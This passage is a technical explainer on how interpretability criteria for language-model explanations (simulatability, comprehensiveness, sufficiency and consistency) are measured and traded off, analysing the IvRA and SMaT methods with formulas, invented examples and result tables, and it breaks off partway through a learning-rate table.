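# Trade-offs among simulatability, faithfulness and consistency when one model is trained for several interpretability criteria

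## What simulatability, faithfulness and consistency measure, and what counts as a trade-off

Interpretability researchers look for ways to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. They most often study language models, which are neural networks that take in text and return a label (such as "positive" for a review) or more text. These models compute their outputs from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a particular output directly from those numbers. An explanation, such as a few highlighted words, is a much smaller stand-in for the computation. It leaves out nearly everything, so researchers disagree about what a good explanation should keep.

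Simulatability is how well an observer, human or machine, can predict the model's outputs with the explanation's help. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. Consistency is how similar the explanations are for inputs that the model treats as similar. Researchers first used these criteria to grade explanations after they were produced. Some now train models to meet them by adding a loss term, a quantity in the training objective that shrinks as the explanation improves. Whether a model that gains on one criterion this way must lose on another depends partly on the model and partly on how the criteria are measured.

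### Attributions and rationales

An attribution scores each part of the input, usually each word, for its importance to the output. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, gives the example of a fake-news detector, where a word's score represents its effect on the probability of the label "fake".

Several methods produce such scores. Attention weights are numbers the network uses to mix information from different words, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Gradients measure how fast the output would change if a word's numerical representation shifted slightly. LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. These methods often disagree about the same model and sentence, which is a good part of why the field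 needs criteria.

A rationale is either a selection of words or sentences from the input or a written justification. Any attribution can be turned into the first kind by choosing how many of the top-scoring words to keep. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the supporting evidence, kept as many words as the annotators had marked on average in each dataset. In other systems, one component of the model selects the rationale, and a second makes the prediction from those words alone.

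### Predicting the model

In the most direct test of simulatability, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output without access to the model. This test is slow and expensive, so most training work uses a second model in place of people.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, describe the usual arrangement, which goes back to work by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020. The model under explanation plays the teacher, T. A student model, S, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs (the teacher's, whether or not they are correct) from a small set of examples. One student learns from the outputs alone. Another also learns to make its own explanations match the teacher's. Both then face new inputs with no explanations attached, and the score is

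SIM(S, T) = the share of new inputs x for which S(x) = T(x).

The value of the explanations is the difference between the two students' scores, which can be small compared with the scores themselves. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the median student trained without explanations matched the teacher on 81.7% of reviews after 500 training examples and on 84.8% after 2,000. A simulatability score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the student would have scored without explanations.

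*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, as the observer. GPT-4 received ten questions similar to a new one, each with the answer and explanation of the model under study. It then predicted how likely that model was to answer "yes" to the new question, without seeing the explanation for it. The topics were matters of judgement, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, because on objective questions a predictor can work out the right answer and assume that the model did too. *ALMANACS* tested four kinds of explanation on two open models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over twelve topics, none of the four made GPT-4's predictions better than they were in a control without explanations. Both models and the predictor are now old, and a stronger predictor might get more out of the same explanations, or need them less.

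Mills and colleagues also argue that an entirely faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, let an observer predict the model on new inputs. Simulatability is therefore necessary for an explanation to be both, and in that ideal case it cannot conflict with faithfulness. But an explanation can help an observer predict the model without being faithful or complete. A good calculus textbook would help an observer predict a model that usually gets calculus right, even though it contains nothing about the model. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that when an explanation gives the answer away, the observer's success is no evidence of the explanation's quality. Real explanations are short and partial, so they can easily do well on one criterion and poorly on the other.

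### Removing and keeping the highlighted words

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how far an explanation agrees with the reasons that people give or find convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They conclude that neither human judgement nor the user's success can establish faithfulness. People cannot check an explanation against the model's reasoning because they do not know that reasoning, which is why they need the explanation.

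The common substitute is to interfere with the input. If the highlighted words really drove the output, then deleting them should hurt the model's confidence, and keeping only them should leave it about where it was. DeYoung and colleagues turned the two halves of that thought into formulas. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in its predicted class on input x, and r for the highlighted words:

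comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good, and so is a low sufficiency score. Many readers find the second confusing, but sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when its input contains only the highlights, so a lower score is better.

An invented example: a model rates a film review as positive with confidence 0.90, and two explanations compete.

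| Explanation | Words marked | Confidence without them | Confidence on them alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

B scores better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency, even though both explanations describe the same model on the same review. Both measures are called faithfulness, so their disagreement has to be settled even before simulatability or consistency is considered.

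This also happens with real scores. DeYoung and colleagues scored attention and gradient explanations of the same models on their seven datasets. On five of them, the gradient explanation had better comprehensiveness but worse sufficiency. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and 0.112 on sufficiency (where lower is better), against 0.129 and 0.097 for attention. The gaps in sufficiency on those five datasets are small (0.009 to 0.015), so any single pair is weak evidence, but the direction is the same in all five. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness is clearer in the same film-review experiment. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a ranking measure), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

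Both scores depend on how many words are removed, and researchers are free to choose that number. To reduce the effect of this choice, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Many later studies report this average, called AOPC ("area over the perturbation curve").

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found a serious problem with comparing AOPC scores between models. They built two simple models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1, and add them up with fixed weights. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1.0, and in both the weights are the perfect attribution. When the inputs are removed one at a time, most important first, the cumulative drops in the first model's output are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average to a comprehensiveness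 of 0.75. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average to 0.90. Removing the inputs in the opposite order gives sufficiencies of 0.50 and 0.35, where lower is better. Both explanations are free of error, but the second model scores better on both measures because it relies on fewer inputs.

Trained networks differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest AOPC score any ordering of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose finding the lowest and highest possible scores for each model and input, and reporting where the explanation's score falls between them. On that scale, both toy models get a perfect score. Edin and colleagues also list eleven published studies that compare raw scores across models.

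When training for interpretability changes the model itself, higher raw comprehensiveness and lower raw sufficiency may mean either that the explanations improved or that the model now relies on fewer words. Relying on fewer words may well be desirable, but it is different from improving the explanations.

The model in the invented example was trained on whole reviews, not on reviews with words removed or on single words, so part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 in the removal test could come from the unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input. Validity requires the change to be of a kind the model was trained on, so a test that masks words counts only if the model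 was trained on masked text. The removal tests in most older studies do not meet the validity condition.

Models that first select words and then predict from only those words do not need the removal test, since the unselected words provably never reach the predictor. DeYoung and colleagues treat them as faithful by construction. But the selector could be passing its decision to the predictor through the positions it highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a classifier on those positions alone. For one select-then-predict model, the classifier recovered the decision on 69% of IMDb reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment leaves open whether the predictor uses this signal. If it did, the highlight would still be faithful in the accepted sense, but a person who read the highlighted words would learn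 almost nothing about what the model will do next.

### What "consistency" refers to

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas researchers use for properties of explanations. It criticizes papers for using the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. This problem is serious for the term "consistency".

In the sense closest to the everyday word, it compares explanations across similar inputs. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, a method that trains a model's attention with a separate loss for each criterion, measure it over pairs of inputs i and j:

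consistency = ρ( distance(H_i, H_j), distance(r_i, r_j) )

Here H is the model's internal representation of an input, averaged over its layers, r is the attribution, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put their items in the same order. The score is high if the pairs of inputs with the closest internal representations also have the closest explanations. Similarity between inputs is therefore measured from the model's representations. Two reviews with the same label may not count as similar since, as Xie and colleagues note, identical predictions do not imply identical reasoning.

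Stability, or robustness, is a near relative. One version in the survey by Subhash and colleagues, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a small distance r of the original:

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The two measures are easy to confuse, but they differ sharply when the explanation is the same for every input. Such an explanation has a max-sensitivity of zero, which is perfect. It gets no credit under the rank correlation, because the distances between explanations are all equal and cannot be ranked. Stability also suits images better than text, because a word cannot be changed by a very small amount.

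Other researchers mask some of an input's words and check whether the explanation of the remaining words stays the same. This resembles stability, but the change to the input is a deletion rather than a small shift. It assumes that masking leaves the input's meaning roughly unchanged for the model.

Consistency can also mean agreement between explanation methods, for instance the correlation between attention scores and gradient scores on the same sentence. Fernandes and colleagues use the word this way when they list the field's criteria. A model could score well on this kind of consistency and badly on consistency across similar inputs, if the explanations from all the methods changed sharply between those inputs but in the same way.

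For language models that explain themselves in words, consistency is judged by comparing answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cites a 2019 result in which an inconsequential change to the prompt led a model to give two directly contradictory explanations. Palikhe and colleagues instead use "consistency" for an axiom from the theory behind SHAP, another attribution method, under which a word's score should not go down if the model changes so that the word matters more.

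It is debatable whether consistency across similar inputs is a separate criterion from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on defining faithfulness, find that many researchers use consistency to test faithfulness. The test relies on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so an explanation that changes when the input and output barely do must be wrong for at least one of the inputs. If this assumption held, training for faithfulness should also make explanations consistent. But it fails when a model reaches the same verdict on two near-identical reviews through different reasoning. A faithful explanation then has to change because the model's reasoning did.

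### Three reasons for a falling score

Suppose a team trains a model for consistency and finds that comprehensiveness has dropped. The drop alone does not reveal what went wrong.

It may be that no explanation could have scored well on both. In the clearest case, which Subhash and colleagues describe, the model's behaviour changes quickly from one input to the next, so an accurate explanation must change quickly too and cannot stay steady. Showing that no explanation can do well on both requires a proof or a search through every possible explanation. The result applies only to that model, because training can make the model smoother and remove the conflict.

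An apparent trade-off may also arise because training missed a better explanation. For example, raw gradients are noisy and often change faster than the model does. According to Subhash and colleagues, averaging the explanations of many neighbouring inputs can make the result both more stable and more faithful. Comparing raw gradients only with a steadier but cruder method would therefore have suggested a trade-off that could be avoided. Finding one explanation that does better on both criteria is enough to refute a claimed trade-off, but repeated failure to find one is only weak evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable.

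The remaining possibility is that scores rise with something they aren't meant to measure, most often the length of the explanation. Xie and colleagues suspect that explanations with more words typically score higher on comprehensiveness. Shortening explanations would then lower that score even if every remaining word were well chosen. Researchers can check for this by comparing explanations of equal length, or by normalising the scores as Edin and colleagues do.

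Ablation studies switch a method's components on and off and record the scores. They show that a score fell under one training procedure, but they seldom show which of these causes was responsible.

### The Pareto front and the weighted sum

The Pareto front is the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. In the invented film-review example, A and B are both on the front, since each is better than the other on one measure. If we add explanations C (comprehensiveness 0.54, sufficiency 0.07) and D (comprehensiveness 0.45, sufficiency 0.05), C is also on the front, because it is better than A on comprehensiveness and better than B on sufficiency. D is off the front, because A is better on both measures. Only moves along the front are trade-offs in the strict sense, so moving from D to A is not one, because it improves both measures.

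Training has to boil several criteria down to one number, and the standard way is a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = λ₁ × loss₁ + λ₂ × loss₂ + …

Each weight λ sets how much its criterion counts. Fernandes and colleagues train student models on a sum of this form, with one term for matching the teacher's outputs and another, weighted by β, for matching its explanations. They set β to 5 for attention explanations and to 0.2 for gradient explanations, for which smaller values worked better. This 25-fold difference between two versions of one experiment is a reason not to read weights as priorities. The terms come in different units, so equal weights are not a neutral setting.

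For the film review, let the loss be w × (1 − comprehensiveness) + (1 − w) × sufficiency. At w = 0.5, explanation B wins with a loss of 0.25 to A's 0.26. Below about w = 0.44, A wins. Explanation C never wins, although it is on the front and is the most balanced of the three. In general, where the front is not convex, minimising a weighted sum selects the extremes and misses the compromises between them. A study that varies only the weights can therefore wrongly conclude that no middle option exists. Another method is to set a minimum standard for one criterion and maximise another subject to it. Subhash and colleagues recommend this form for robustness, with faithfulness as the constraint. If sufficiency is capped at 0.08, C has the highest comprehensiveness of the explanations that remain.

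## IvRA: one attention module with a separate training loss for each criterion

Xie and colleagues presented IvRA (Interpretability via Regularized Attention) in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models. IvRA uses separate losses for simulatability, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and consistency to train a single module that turns the model's attention into an attribution. Earlier methods trained for only some of these criteria, and each produced its explanations differently. With IvRA, researchers can switch losses on and off while keeping the form of the explanation the same, which makes it convenient for studying trade-offs. But some of the losses match the scores they are meant to improve much better than others do, and the consistency loss matches its score worst.

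### From attention to one score per word

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head controls how much information the representation of one word takes from every other word. The head computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key, and multiplies one word's query by another word's key. The Softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger products giving larger weights. In "the film was not good", a head might give "not" a large weight when it updates the representation of "good".

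For a text of L words, each attention head produces an L × L table of weights. The small ELECTRA model that Fernandes and colleagues used for film reviews has 12 layers with 4 heads each, so a 200-word review produces 48 tables of 40,000 weights, while an attribution for that review needs only 200 numbers, one per word. Researchers commonly average over all the heads or over just those in the last layer, but there is no strong reason to think that either average is right.

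Fernandes and colleagues replaced the plain average with a learned one. Their method, SMaT (Scaffold-Maximizing Training), gives each head a weight λ, averages the head's query-key products over all the query words, adds up the weighted results and applies Softmax to get one score per word. IvRA learns weights at three levels instead of one. Writing ω for the feature weights, λ for the head weights and η for the layer weights, and "norm" for a normalising function, the steps are:

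Q̃ = norm(ω_Q ⊙ Q) and K̃ = norm(ω_K ⊙ K), for each head

ψ = the average over words n of q̃ₙK̃ᵀ, for each head

Ψ = norm(λ₁ψ₁, λ₂ψ₂, …), for each layer

r = the sum over layers of norm(ηΨ)

The features are the individual numbers in a query or key, and ⊙ multiplies each by its own weight. The final r has one score for each word.

Xie and colleagues tested the three levels by training with only one switched on at a time. Feature weights reduced the loss most on all four criteria, followed by head weights and then layer weights. Using all three was best, though sometimes only marginally better than using feature weights alone. Most of IvRA's advantage over SMaT's module therefore seems to come from the feature weights.

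### Softmax and Sparsemax

The normalising function can be Softmax or Sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced. Softmax gives every word a weight above zero. Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to the original scores. It does this by subtracting the same threshold from every score and setting any negative results to zero.

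Suppose three words have raw scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The Sparsemax threshold is 0.4, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the third word drops out of the explanation.

Sparse attention does not necessarily make a model less accurate. Martins and Astudillo compared Sparsemax and Softmax attention in a small recurrent network that predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Test accuracy was 82.20% with Sparsemax and 82.08% with Softmax.

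### The simulatability loss

IvRA's simulatability loss uses the student-teacher arrangement described earlier. With M as the teacher, S as the student, and r and r* as their explanations, the loss has two parts:

simulatability loss = cross-entropy(M's prediction, S's prediction) + KL(r, r*)

Cross-entropy is large when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of weights differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

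The teacher's explanation affects the student only through training, so finding out whether a small change to λ helps would mean training a student with the changed explanations and testing it. Fernandes and colleagues treat this as a two-level optimisation problem. The inner level trains the student on the teacher's outputs and explanations, and the outer level adjusts the explanation weights so that the trained student predicts the teacher better. Running the inner level to the end for every outer step would take far too much computation, so they take a single student step at a time. They then compute one further trial step, work out how changing the explanation weights would change its result, update those weights and discard the trial step.

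The student doesn't see explanations at test time, so the explainer can't help it predict by leaking the label through them. Fernandes and colleagues report that an earlier explainer, which Treviso and Martins trained directly for simulatability, sometimes learned to leak the label by selecting only punctuation or stopwords.

On film reviews, SMaT raised the median student's agreement with the teacher from 81.7% to 91.5% with 500 training examples, and from 84.8% to 92.8% with 2,000. But with 2,000 examples, students trained on plain last-layer attention reached 91.5%, so learning the head weights added little over the best fixed method. Some explanations lowered agreement. With 1,000 examples, students who learned from gradients multiplied by the input scored 81.2%, about two points below students given no explanations.

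IvRA makes two changes to this procedure. First, SMaT trains only the explainer and leaves the teacher unchanged, but in IvRA accuracy varies with the choice of loss, so training also changes the model's predictions. Second, SMaT's outer objective contains only the match between predictions, whereas IvRA's published equations use the full loss at both levels, including the divergence between explanations. The outer step can therefore reduce the loss by making the teacher's explanation easier to copy, even if copying it teaches the student nothing new.

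### The comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses

IvRA's two faithfulness losses closely follow those of Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, a framework that trains a model together with a component that selects its rationales. Let CE(x) be the model's cross-entropy on input x, which is minus the logarithm of its confidence in the chosen class, and let t be the top-scoring words:

comprehensiveness loss = μ_c + max(−μ_c, CE(x) − CE(x without t))

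sufficiency loss = μ_s + max(−μ_s, CE(t alone) − CE(x))

The margins μ_c and μ_s limit how low the losses can go. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without a margin the model could keep lowering the comprehensiveness loss by making ever worse predictions on texts with the highlighted words removed. Xie and colleagues tried margins from 0.1 to 1 and report results with μ_c = 1 and μ_s = 0.1.

These margins set different targets. The comprehensiveness loss reaches zero once removing the highlighted words divides the model's confidence by about 2.7, as in a drop from 0.90 to 0.33. The sufficiency loss reaches zero only if the model is about 10% more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the whole text, as in a rise from 0.90 to 0.995. If confidence on the whole text is above about 0.905, the target would exceed 1, so the loss cannot reach zero. Training can then lower the loss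 by making the model less confident on whole texts, though the ordinary loss for correct answers counteracts this. Xie and colleagues found that two other sufficiency losses also worked, one of which penalises any difference between the cross-entropies for the whole text and for the highlighted words alone.

In the invented film-review example, explanation A has a comprehensiveness loss of 0.19 and a sufficiency loss of 0.12, while explanation B has losses of 0 and 0.22. The two losses rank the explanations in opposite orders, as the scores did. Chan and colleagues saw the same tension when training one version of UNIREX. Adding the sufficiency loss to the comprehensiveness loss improved sufficiency from 0.310 to 0.113 (lower is better) but reduced comprehensiveness from 0.350 to 0.302 (higher is better).

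The faithfulness losses rely on selecting the top-scoring words, and a tiny change in the scores usually leaves that selection unchanged. Gradients therefore carry no signal through the selection about which words to highlight. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for UNIREX, whose faithfulness losses mainly adjust the model so that it depends on whatever words the explanation has picked. IvRA's equations contain the same selection step, so the same limit should apply, although its explanations can still shift indirectly because the model's queries and keys feed into them.

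In an ablation of UNIREX, Chan and colleagues trained one model with the words that annotators had marked as its fixed highlights, and another with the words they had not marked. Comprehensiveness was similar, at 0.232 (± 0.088) for the marked words and 0.242 (± 0.010) for the unmarked ones. Sufficiency, where lower is better, favoured the marked words, at 0.249 against 0.357. After this kind of training, highlights with a high comprehensiveness score may be perfectly faithful to the new model, but the score is weak evidence that the method has found the words on which the original model relied.

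### The consistency loss

For two inputs i and j, with internal representations H and explanations r, the consistency loss is:

consistency loss = KL(r_i, r_j) / (distance(H_i, H_j) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the model represents two inputs as nearly identical, the denominator is small, so any difference between their explanations produces a large loss. Xie and colleagues average the loss over all 2,016 pairs in each batch of 64 inputs, which is why consistency takes the most computation to train of all the criteria.

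This loss is flawed because a model can minimize it by giving every input the same explanation. KL is never negative and is zero when two explanations are the same, so a constant explanation gives the lowest possible loss on every pair. The loss penalizes differences between explanations of similar inputs but does not require explanations of different inputs to be far apart.

IvRA's module can produce such an explanation if the feature weights on the keys are all zero. Softmax and Sparsemax both turn a list of zeros into equal values, so every word has the same key after normalisation. Every word then gets the same score, and all inputs of the same length get the same explanation.

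The rank correlation that Xie and colleagues use to *measure* consistency gives such explanations no credit. In an invented case, three two-word inputs A, B and C have representations at distances of 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C) and 3 (A to C). Each explanation divides its weight between the two words:

| Weight on the first word in A, B, C | Average consistency loss (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
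|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.53, 0.51 | 0.0008 | −1 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

The explanations in the top row have a perfect score but the highest loss. Those in the middle row have the worst possible score and a loss about sixty times lower. Training on this loss can therefore make the score worse.

The formula has two further weaknesses. Doubling all the distances between representations nearly halves the loss and leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so a model that can alter its representations can lower the loss without changing its explanations. KL also becomes infinite if one explanation gives a word position some weight and the other gives it exactly zero, which is why Martins and Astudillo rejected it for sparse outputs. IvRA's published loss adds a constant to the distance but none to the explanations, so the Sparsemax version must rely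 on some correction in the code or on such mismatches being rare.

Xie and colleagues tried an alternative that avoids the constant solution by pulling together the explanations of inputs from the same class and pushing apart those from different classes. They found that it gave lower consistency and took longer. It also assumes that inputs with the same label should have similar explanations, an assumption they reject elsewhere in the paper.

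The models that Xie and colleagues trained have defined, positive consistency scores, so they did not collapse completely. This may be because Xie and colleagues report the best iteration of each model from 20 passes through the data. If they chose it by its consistency score, they would have passed over any collapsed version.

### Results for one criterion at a time

Xie and colleagues trained ELECTRA separately for each criterion on three datasets: IMDb film reviews, SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another) and SQuAD (answering questions about a passage). The table shows means and standard errors over five runs. Its last column shows the best result among five methods with no learned weights: two attention averages, two gradient methods and LIME.

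| Criterion | Dataset | IvRA, Softmax | IvRA, Sparsemax | SMaT | Best without learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (higher is better) | IMDb | 0.928 ± 0.055 | 0.944 ± 0.019 | 0.926 ± 0.035 | 0.916 ± 0.038 |
| | SNLI | 0.922 ± 0.047 | 0.939 ± 0.027 | 0.912 ± 0.013 | 0.908 ± 0.029 |
| | SQuAD | 0.888 ± 0.028 | 0.897 ± 0.019 | 0.881 ± 0.043 | 0.837 ± 0.042 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | IMDb | 0.323 ± 0.080 | 0.273 ± 0.107 | 0.275 ± 0.253 | 0.148 ± 0.033 |
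| | SNLI | 0.427 ± 0.084 | 0.360 ± 0.061 | 0.350 ± 0.081 | 0.179 ± 0.111 |
| | SQuAD | 0.126 ± 0.031 | 0.111 ± 0.088 | 0.121 ± 0.066 | 0.092 ± 0.011 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | IMDb | 0.132 ± 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.030 | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.130 ± 0.018 |
| | SNLI | 0.364 ± 0.087 | 0.220 ± 0.055 | 0.330 ± 0.041 | 0.401 ± 0.038 |
| | SQuAD | 0.589 ± 0.032 | 0.459 ± 0.033 | 0.530 ± 0.012 | 0.531 ± 0.017 |
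| Consistency (higher is better) | IMDb | 0.378 ± 0.005 | 0.366 ± 0.037 | 0.340 ± 0.003 | 0.338 ± 0.038 |
| | SNLI | 0.336 ± 0.052 | 0.357 ± 0.042 | 0.333 ± 0.031 | 0.273 ± 0.172 |
| | SQuAD | 0.250 ± 0.14 | 0.284 ± 0.07 | 0.247 ± 0.052 | 0.224 ± 0.224 |

One version of IvRA has the best mean in every row, but many of the leads are small relative to the standard errors. On IMDb, Sparsemax beats plain last-layer attention on simulatability by 0.028, with standard errors of 0.019 and 0.038. The comparison also lacks a student trained without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 0.944 score is due to the explanations. The 84.8% baseline from Fernandes and colleagues can't be used instead, because Xie and colleagues trained their IMDb students on more examples (5,000).

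The gains in sufficiency are the clearest. Sparsemax lowers the score on IMDb to 0.040, while no other method gets below 0.129. Comprehensiveness roughly doubles on IMDb and SNLI compared with the methods that learn no weights, but the doubts about raw scores apply most strongly here, because the loss can raise the score by changing the model.

Sparsemax has the better mean on simulatability and sufficiency, and Softmax on comprehensiveness, on all three datasets. No single difference in simulatability or comprehensiveness is convincing, but Xie and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset when they repeated the experiments with GPT-2 (medium) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. For each of these three criteria, the same method therefore has the better mean in all nine combinations of model and dataset. These comparisons aren't independent, since the models share datasets,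 but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be noise. Consistency is the only criterion on which neither method is clearly better.

The choice of normaliser therefore favours some criteria over others even before anyone combines two losses. Xie and colleagues attribute this to length, arguing that Softmax helps comprehensiveness by spreading weight over more words, while short explanations are easier for a student to follow. Length can't fully explain the comprehensiveness result, because the test removes a fixed share of the words however the weight is spread. A more likely cause is that Sparsemax doesn't rank words with zero weight. If only 10 words in a 200-word review have weight, the 20% cut-off removes those 10 and 30 others in arbitrary order. Softmax would have chosen the other 30 by rank, so removing them should hurt the model's prediction more. The sufficiency test barely penalises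 the missing ranking, because it keeps the selected words, and keeping 30 arbitrary words along with the 10 important ones does little harm.

The account of simulatability is also incomplete. Fernandes and colleagues also found Sparsemax much better than Softmax when the model predicts translation quality. The correlation between student and teacher was 0.863 with Sparsemax and 0.744 with Softmax, compared with 0.772 for students without explanations. But their method, SMaT, applies Sparsemax only to the weights on the attention heads and always uses Softmax for the final word scores. Its explanations therefore give every word some weight, so short explanations can't be why Sparsemax did better. The improvement may come more from ignoring unhelpful heads than from ignoring unhelpful words.

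The criteria also favour different training settings. Xie and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and its decay for Llama-2 on IMDb. The setting with the best simulatability (94.3%) had a consistency of only 0.220, while the one with the best consistency (0.430) had a simulatability of 80.7%. The errors on consistency are large, at about 0.11, but training for both criteria at once with a single learning rate is likely to worsen the result on at least one of them.

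### Agreement with human annotators

Xie and colleagues did not train for plausibility, because that would require human annotations for each dataset. They measured it afterwards on film reviews in which annotators had marked the words that supported the verdict. The score (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

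| Explanation | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| IvRA trained for simulatability | 0.78 ± 0.03 |
| SMaT | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| IvRA trained for sufficiency | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| IvRA trained for comprehensiveness | 0.62 ± 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.58 ± 0.04 |
| IvRA trained for consistency | 0.53 ± 0.06 |

All four IvRA models use Sparsemax, so the spread from 0.53 to 0.78 comes from the training loss alone. Simulatability training produces highlights closest to the annotators', even though the student is a model and the loss uses no human judgements. Fernandes and colleagues found the same with SMaT, which scored 0.73, close to the 0.75 they got by using the annotations to pick the single best attention head. Training for comprehensiveness or consistency produces less plausible highlights than a plain average of the attention weights.

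The consistency score is indistinguishable from guessing. An explanation that gives every word the same weight would score exactly 0.5, so training may have pushed the explanations towards this constant solution. However, highlights that depend on a word's position and ignore its meaning would also score close to 0.5, so the score isn't proof.

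## IvRA: what happened when the losses were combined

The IvRA models described so far are specialists, each trained for a single criterion. Xie and colleagues also trained models with several of the losses at once. These combined models scored worse on every criterion than the specialist for that criterion. The results do not justify Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the criteria conflict, because a specialist should win this comparison even if the criteria are compatible, and several features of the experiment increase its advantage.

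### The mixed-criteria experiment

Four losses can be used in 15 combinations: four single losses, six pairs, four triples and the full set. Xie and colleagues score the resulting models on all four criteria and express each score as an Average Relative Gain, the mean percentage change from the specialist for that criterion. If the comprehensiveness specialist scores 0.30 and a combined model scores 0.24, the combined model's gain is −20%. For sufficiency, where lower is better, a rise has to count as a negative gain.

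All the gains were negative. Training for consistency harmed the other criteria most. Simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible pair, with the smallest declines in both directions. Xie and colleagues present the gains as a heatmap, but their discussion gives only directions and rankings, not sizes.

Some of these comparisons involve a criterion that the model was never trained for. Xie and colleagues illustrate their result with one such comparison, in which models trained for simulatability have lower comprehensiveness than models trained for comprehensiveness. This shows that training for simulatability is not a substitute for training for comprehensiveness. It is not evidence that the two conflict, because the simulatability models were trained without a comprehensiveness loss. Showing a conflict would require models trained for both.

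### Why the specialist should win

Suppose that training works perfectly, and write L_a for the loss of criterion a. The specialist then reaches the lowest value of L_a that the model can have. A combined model minimises L_a + L_b, so its value of L_a can match the specialist's but can't be lower:

L_a(specialist) ≤ L_a(combined model)

In principle, the gain is zero if a single model can minimise both losses and negative otherwise. Positive gains can occur only because real training is imperfect and the scores differ from the losses. Adding a second loss sometimes leads training to a better solution for the first than it would have found alone. The uniformly negative gains suggest that this didn't happen here, or that the effect was too weak to matter. Otherwise, the size of the gains matters more than their sign, since a gain of −1% on every criterion would be a very good result for anyone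 who wants one model to meet them all.

The way Xie and colleagues chose their specialists adds to their lead. They searched for good learning rates and report the best iteration of each model from 20 passes through the data. If a score varied randomly and independently between passes, the best of 20 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Successive passes aren't independent, so the real advantage is smaller. But a single combined model can have this advantage on all four criteria only if the same pass is best for each of them.

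### One learning rate for four losses

The learning-rate search on Llama-2 and IMDb shows how far a score can fall without any second loss. Xie and colleagues tried 16 settings, each combining one of four initial learning rates with one of four decay factors (a factor of 1 means no decay). The table gives the three settings that were best for at least one criterion. Brackets show each score's relative gain against the best setting for that criterion.

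| Best setting for | Initial rate and decay factor | Simulatability | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.00003, 0.75 | 94.31% | 0.289 (−11%) | 0.185 (−1,056%) | 0.220 (−49%) |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 0.0003, 0.5 | 86.02% (−9%) | 0.325 | 0.016 | 0.381 (−11%) |
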